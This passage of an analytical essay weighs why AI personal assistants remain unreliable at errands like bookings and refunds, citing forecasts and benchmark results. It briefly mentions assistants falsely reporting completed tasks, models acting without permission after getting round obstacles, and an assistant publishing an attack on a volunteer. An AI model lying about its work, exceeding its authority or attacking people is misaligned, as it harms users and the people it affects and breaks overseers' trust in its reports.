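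The low usage did not last. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October 2026. Weil's forecast about hotel bookings seems to have been about a year early, at least for a feature people can buy. That error is typical of AI companies, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

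So most forecasters underestimated what models would be able to do, while the companies were too optimistic about agents doing people's errands. This is roughly what we would expect if AI becomes able to do tasks before it can do them dependably.

### Andrej Karpathy on a decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, the podcaster Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* why he expected a "decade of agents" when others in the industry were talking about a year. Karpathy replied that agents "just don't work". He said they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well, and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems could be fixed and estimated that it would take ten years, based on his intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

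Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars informs the forecast. A friend at Waymo gave him a perfect driverless ride around 2014, and a decade later the work was still unfinished. He attributes this to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes about as much work as the one before.

Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. If an assistant gets 90% of errands right today, at Tesla's pace it would reach 99.9% between the spring of 2030 and the end of 2031. For someone who gives it ten errands a day, failures would drop from one a day to one every 100 days. Software assistants may improve faster, and Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical.

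Barely a year into the decade, programming has already moved faster than his remarks implied. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, writes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had needed correcting too often for him to use it every day. Then Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, less than six weeks after the interview, and got most of Willison's everyday coding problems right.

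Karpathy was using a demanding definition, so this does not refute him. Willison (2025) pointed out in a post about the interview that Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern. An intern remembers what the boss explained the day before. The Codex user whose drive to Salt Lake was missing from the calendar did not have an assistant that could reliably do that.

### A joint forecast for 2029

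In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a co-author of AI 2027 joined two prominent sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The two sides disagree about superintelligence, but none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably handle "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. They think the same about shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings.

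Their main reason is the long tail of rare errors. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient flight but would not accidentally book one to London. They think an AI system in 2029 may sometimes get distracted by the website, fail to book anything, and then lie about it. The AI 2027 group thinks a fix is plausible by late 2030 and probable by late 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer.

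"Not that surprised" is a weak claim, and a company could prove the worry groundless well before 2029. Still, the doubt about flight bookings is notable because it comes from people who think superintelligence may be a few years away.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for integration as the hard part goes roughly like this:

1. Models can already do the separate steps of most errands.
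2. When an assistant fails, the usual cause is missing access, permissions or checks.
3. Engineering can supply these, and users will trust the assistant as it proves itself.
4. So dependability will lag behind capability for a while and then catch up.

Models can do nearly all the steps of a task like the television refund, though tests by Liu and by Staab and colleagues showed that they are weaker at deciding when to ask the user and who may see a private fact. The larger difficulty is reliability. An assistant that books London once in every hundred requests for Paris can book flights, but it isn't dependable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* calls this the "capability-reliability gap" and treats it as a major barrier to useful agents. The argument that integration is the hard part requires models to do each step correctly nearly every time, and there is much less evidence that they do.

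Missing access, permissions and checks cause most failures on some tasks but not on others. Better engineering around the same model removed about a third of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in iOSWorld, and up to 63% of one model's leaking sequences in the PrivacyFlow tests. But in Liu's shopping tests, a larger model helped far more than better prompts and web pages did, and on MyPCBench, many tasks went unfinished even with every account open. Integration accounts for a large share of failures in these tests, but calling it the usual cause would be an overstatement.

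This premise could also become true by definition, because after almost any mistake somebody can describe a check that would have caught it. Muse's sharing of Matt Robb's address, for instance, could count as either a missing approval prompt or poor judgement. The premise means little unless a "missing check" is one that engineers could have written before the failure and that does not depend on a clever model. That definition includes a spending limit but excludes a second model that reads each email for signs of trouble, because such a check gets better as models do.

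Engineers can build logs, limits and safe retries, but they can't make Amazon give Muse access, and nobody has yet found a complete defence against prompt injection.

Trust also takes time. In *I Trust My Car More Than My AI Agent*, Jozefiak (2026) describes living with a home-made agent that does real work every day, and still worrying about what it might break. Jozefiak attributes trust to repetition and predictable outcomes, which the car has provided over about 100,000 kilometres. To be 95% confident that an assistant fails less than once in 1,000 errands, a user would have to see about 3,000 succeed in a row, which takes 300 days at ten a day.

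Few assistants keep the same model for 300 days. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. A new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, so some of what the user learned from the old one no longer applies. The maker has an easier job, because its millions of users can run 3,000 errands in minutes. But it has to know which errands failed, and people will have to believe the figures it publishes.

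The remaining conclusion is that dependability lags behind ability and then catches up. Rabanser and colleagues found the lag, with ability improving rapidly over two years while reliability improved only slightly. Willison gives the best example of catching up, but it fits poorly with the argument that integration is the hard part. Claude Code was nine months old when it became dependable for everyday use, and the change that month was to the model. OpenAI's Codex improved in much the same way when GPT-5.1 came out, also in November 2025, so a lucky update to one tool probably doesn't explain the improvement.

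Defenders of the integration argument can reply that Opus 4.5 would have been far less useful without the nine months of work on the tool around it. Willison was also describing personal experience, not a controlled test. Still, a better model made the tool dependable in this case, whereas defenders of the argument would expect that to come from better integration.

### Better models may make connectors unnecessary

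According to one rival explanation, integration is tedious but will soon stop mattering. A person can use any website without a connector, so a model that reads screens as well as a person won't need one either. A model that programs well can also build any missing connection. When Willison asked Fable 5 to fix a display glitch in the Safari browser, the model, without being asked, made its own screenshot tool and set up a small server to collect the browser's logs.

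This is strong evidence about the technical part of integration. I expect models to do much of the work of writing and repairing connectors, but that ability doesn't give them permission to use an account. A human secretary needs no connector to use a bank's website and still can't open the boss's account without authority. In another of Willison's experiments, a model used five microphones to locate a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres, but Willison had given it access to them.

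Skill at getting round obstacles can also lead a model to act without permission, which is part of the reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Judgement and honesty may be the limit

Others conclude from that cancellation that the model's character is the hard part. An assistant that reports a cancellation it never made, or publishes an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code, already has the access it needs, and more access would let it do more harm. This view also explains why Apple and Amazon struggled for so long with Siri and Alexa+ even though they owned the devices.

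Supporters of integration can answer that organisations have always relied on fallible and occasionally dishonest people. Companies manage that risk by requiring two signatures on large cheques, limiting what each employee can spend and having somebody else check the books. Fixed limits on an assistant provide the same protection for payments and deletions.

Such limits help much less with correspondence, so the judgement view is stronger there. Also, unlike the mistakes of a firm's clerks, which vary from clerk to clerk, a flaw in one model can appear in millions of households on the same day.

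### People and organisations may set the pace

A third explanation is that people and organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that this slow change will limit the pace of the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made the related argument that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

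Their argument extends easily to personal assistants, though they were not writing about them. Shops have to decide whether to admit software, banks whether to charge for records, and courts who pays for a mistake. Karpathy expected something similar, and asked what the equivalent would be of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo to stop it. Amazon's pop-up for Muse users is a good candidate.

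A personal assistant, however, needs less institutional change than a hospital does. One adult can sign up in an evening without retraining any staff, as millions did for Muse. Computer use lets an assistant work with a shop that has changed nothing, until the shop objects. The need for institutional change is therefore a much better explanation for errands that depend on reluctant companies than for sorting a mailbox.

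Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In the team's own trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Errands differ in a similar way, since software can check whether a $300 refund reached a bank account, but not whether an assistant has handled a family's correspondence well. Coding agents may have become dependable first because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. If so, Willison's experience is a poor guide to how soon an assistant will manage a mailbox, and assistants should become reliable at refunds well before correspondence.

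### What would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | If integration is the limit | If the model is the limit | If organisations are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, richer access and better checks | Most failed errands now succeed | Little improvement, and perhaps more harm | Improvement only where companies cooperate |
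| Better model, same access and checks | Little improvement | Most failed errands now succeed | Refused logins and blocked purchases continue |
| Same product, in a country that makes companies admit assistants | Improvement only where access was missing | Little improvement | Much wider use than elsewhere |

A test with a better model should count harmful actions separately from finished errands, because a single success rate would not show whether both had improved. If the assistant finishes more errands but makes false reports and takes unauthorised actions as often as before, then it was limited by skill and is still limited by judgement.

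The best study design would vary the model and its access separately and then together, because their effects can multiply. Suppose an errand succeeds only if the connection works and the model decides correctly, and each happens independently 60% of the time. Then 36% of errands succeed. Raising either rate to 90% lifts success to 54%, a gain of 18 points. Raising both lifts it to 81%, a gain of 45 points, which is nine more than the two separate gains combined. The iOSWorld results fit this pattern, since the richer screen description helped mainly the stronger models. When the effects multiply in this way, neither the model nor the access can be singled out as the hard part.

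### When people will hand errands over

Even a dependable assistant would need willing users. The available surveys mostly concern travel. OAG's *AI in Travel* cites figures from GetYourGuide, which sells tours and activities, showing that 69% of people have used AI to plan a trip but only 17% have used it to book an activity. Expedia found that only 8% were comfortable letting AI complete a booking.

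These numbers may understate what people will accept. Few products could complete a booking until recently, and OAG says many believe a new service from Mindtrip, Sabre and PayPal is the first to handle a flight booking from start to finish. PrivacySim found that people's survey answers about sharing data are also a poor guide to what they do. If the 8% figure held for all US adults, more than 20 million people would be comfortable with it, about twice as many as had set up Muse by October. None of these figures covers giving an assistant access to a mailbox or bank account, which is a bigger step than letting it book a hotel.

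Reluctance could also last. TNMT sketches four futures for booking a flight ten years from now. In one, AI search is routine, but travellers still refuse to let an agent make the final booking, and airlines have put only some of their fares and seat maps into a form that agents can reliably use. TNMT gives this scenario no probability, but a better model would not remove either obstacle.

People may therefore start delegating routinely long before they stop checking the results. The joint forecast for 2029 allows for this, since both camps expect AI to be reliable enough to be useful wherever a person can reasonably verify the work. Choosing a flight might take an hour, but checking the date, airport and price takes less than a minute. If an assistant chooses the flight and leaves the user to confirm the purchase, the user saves most of that time and can still catch a mistaken ticket to London.
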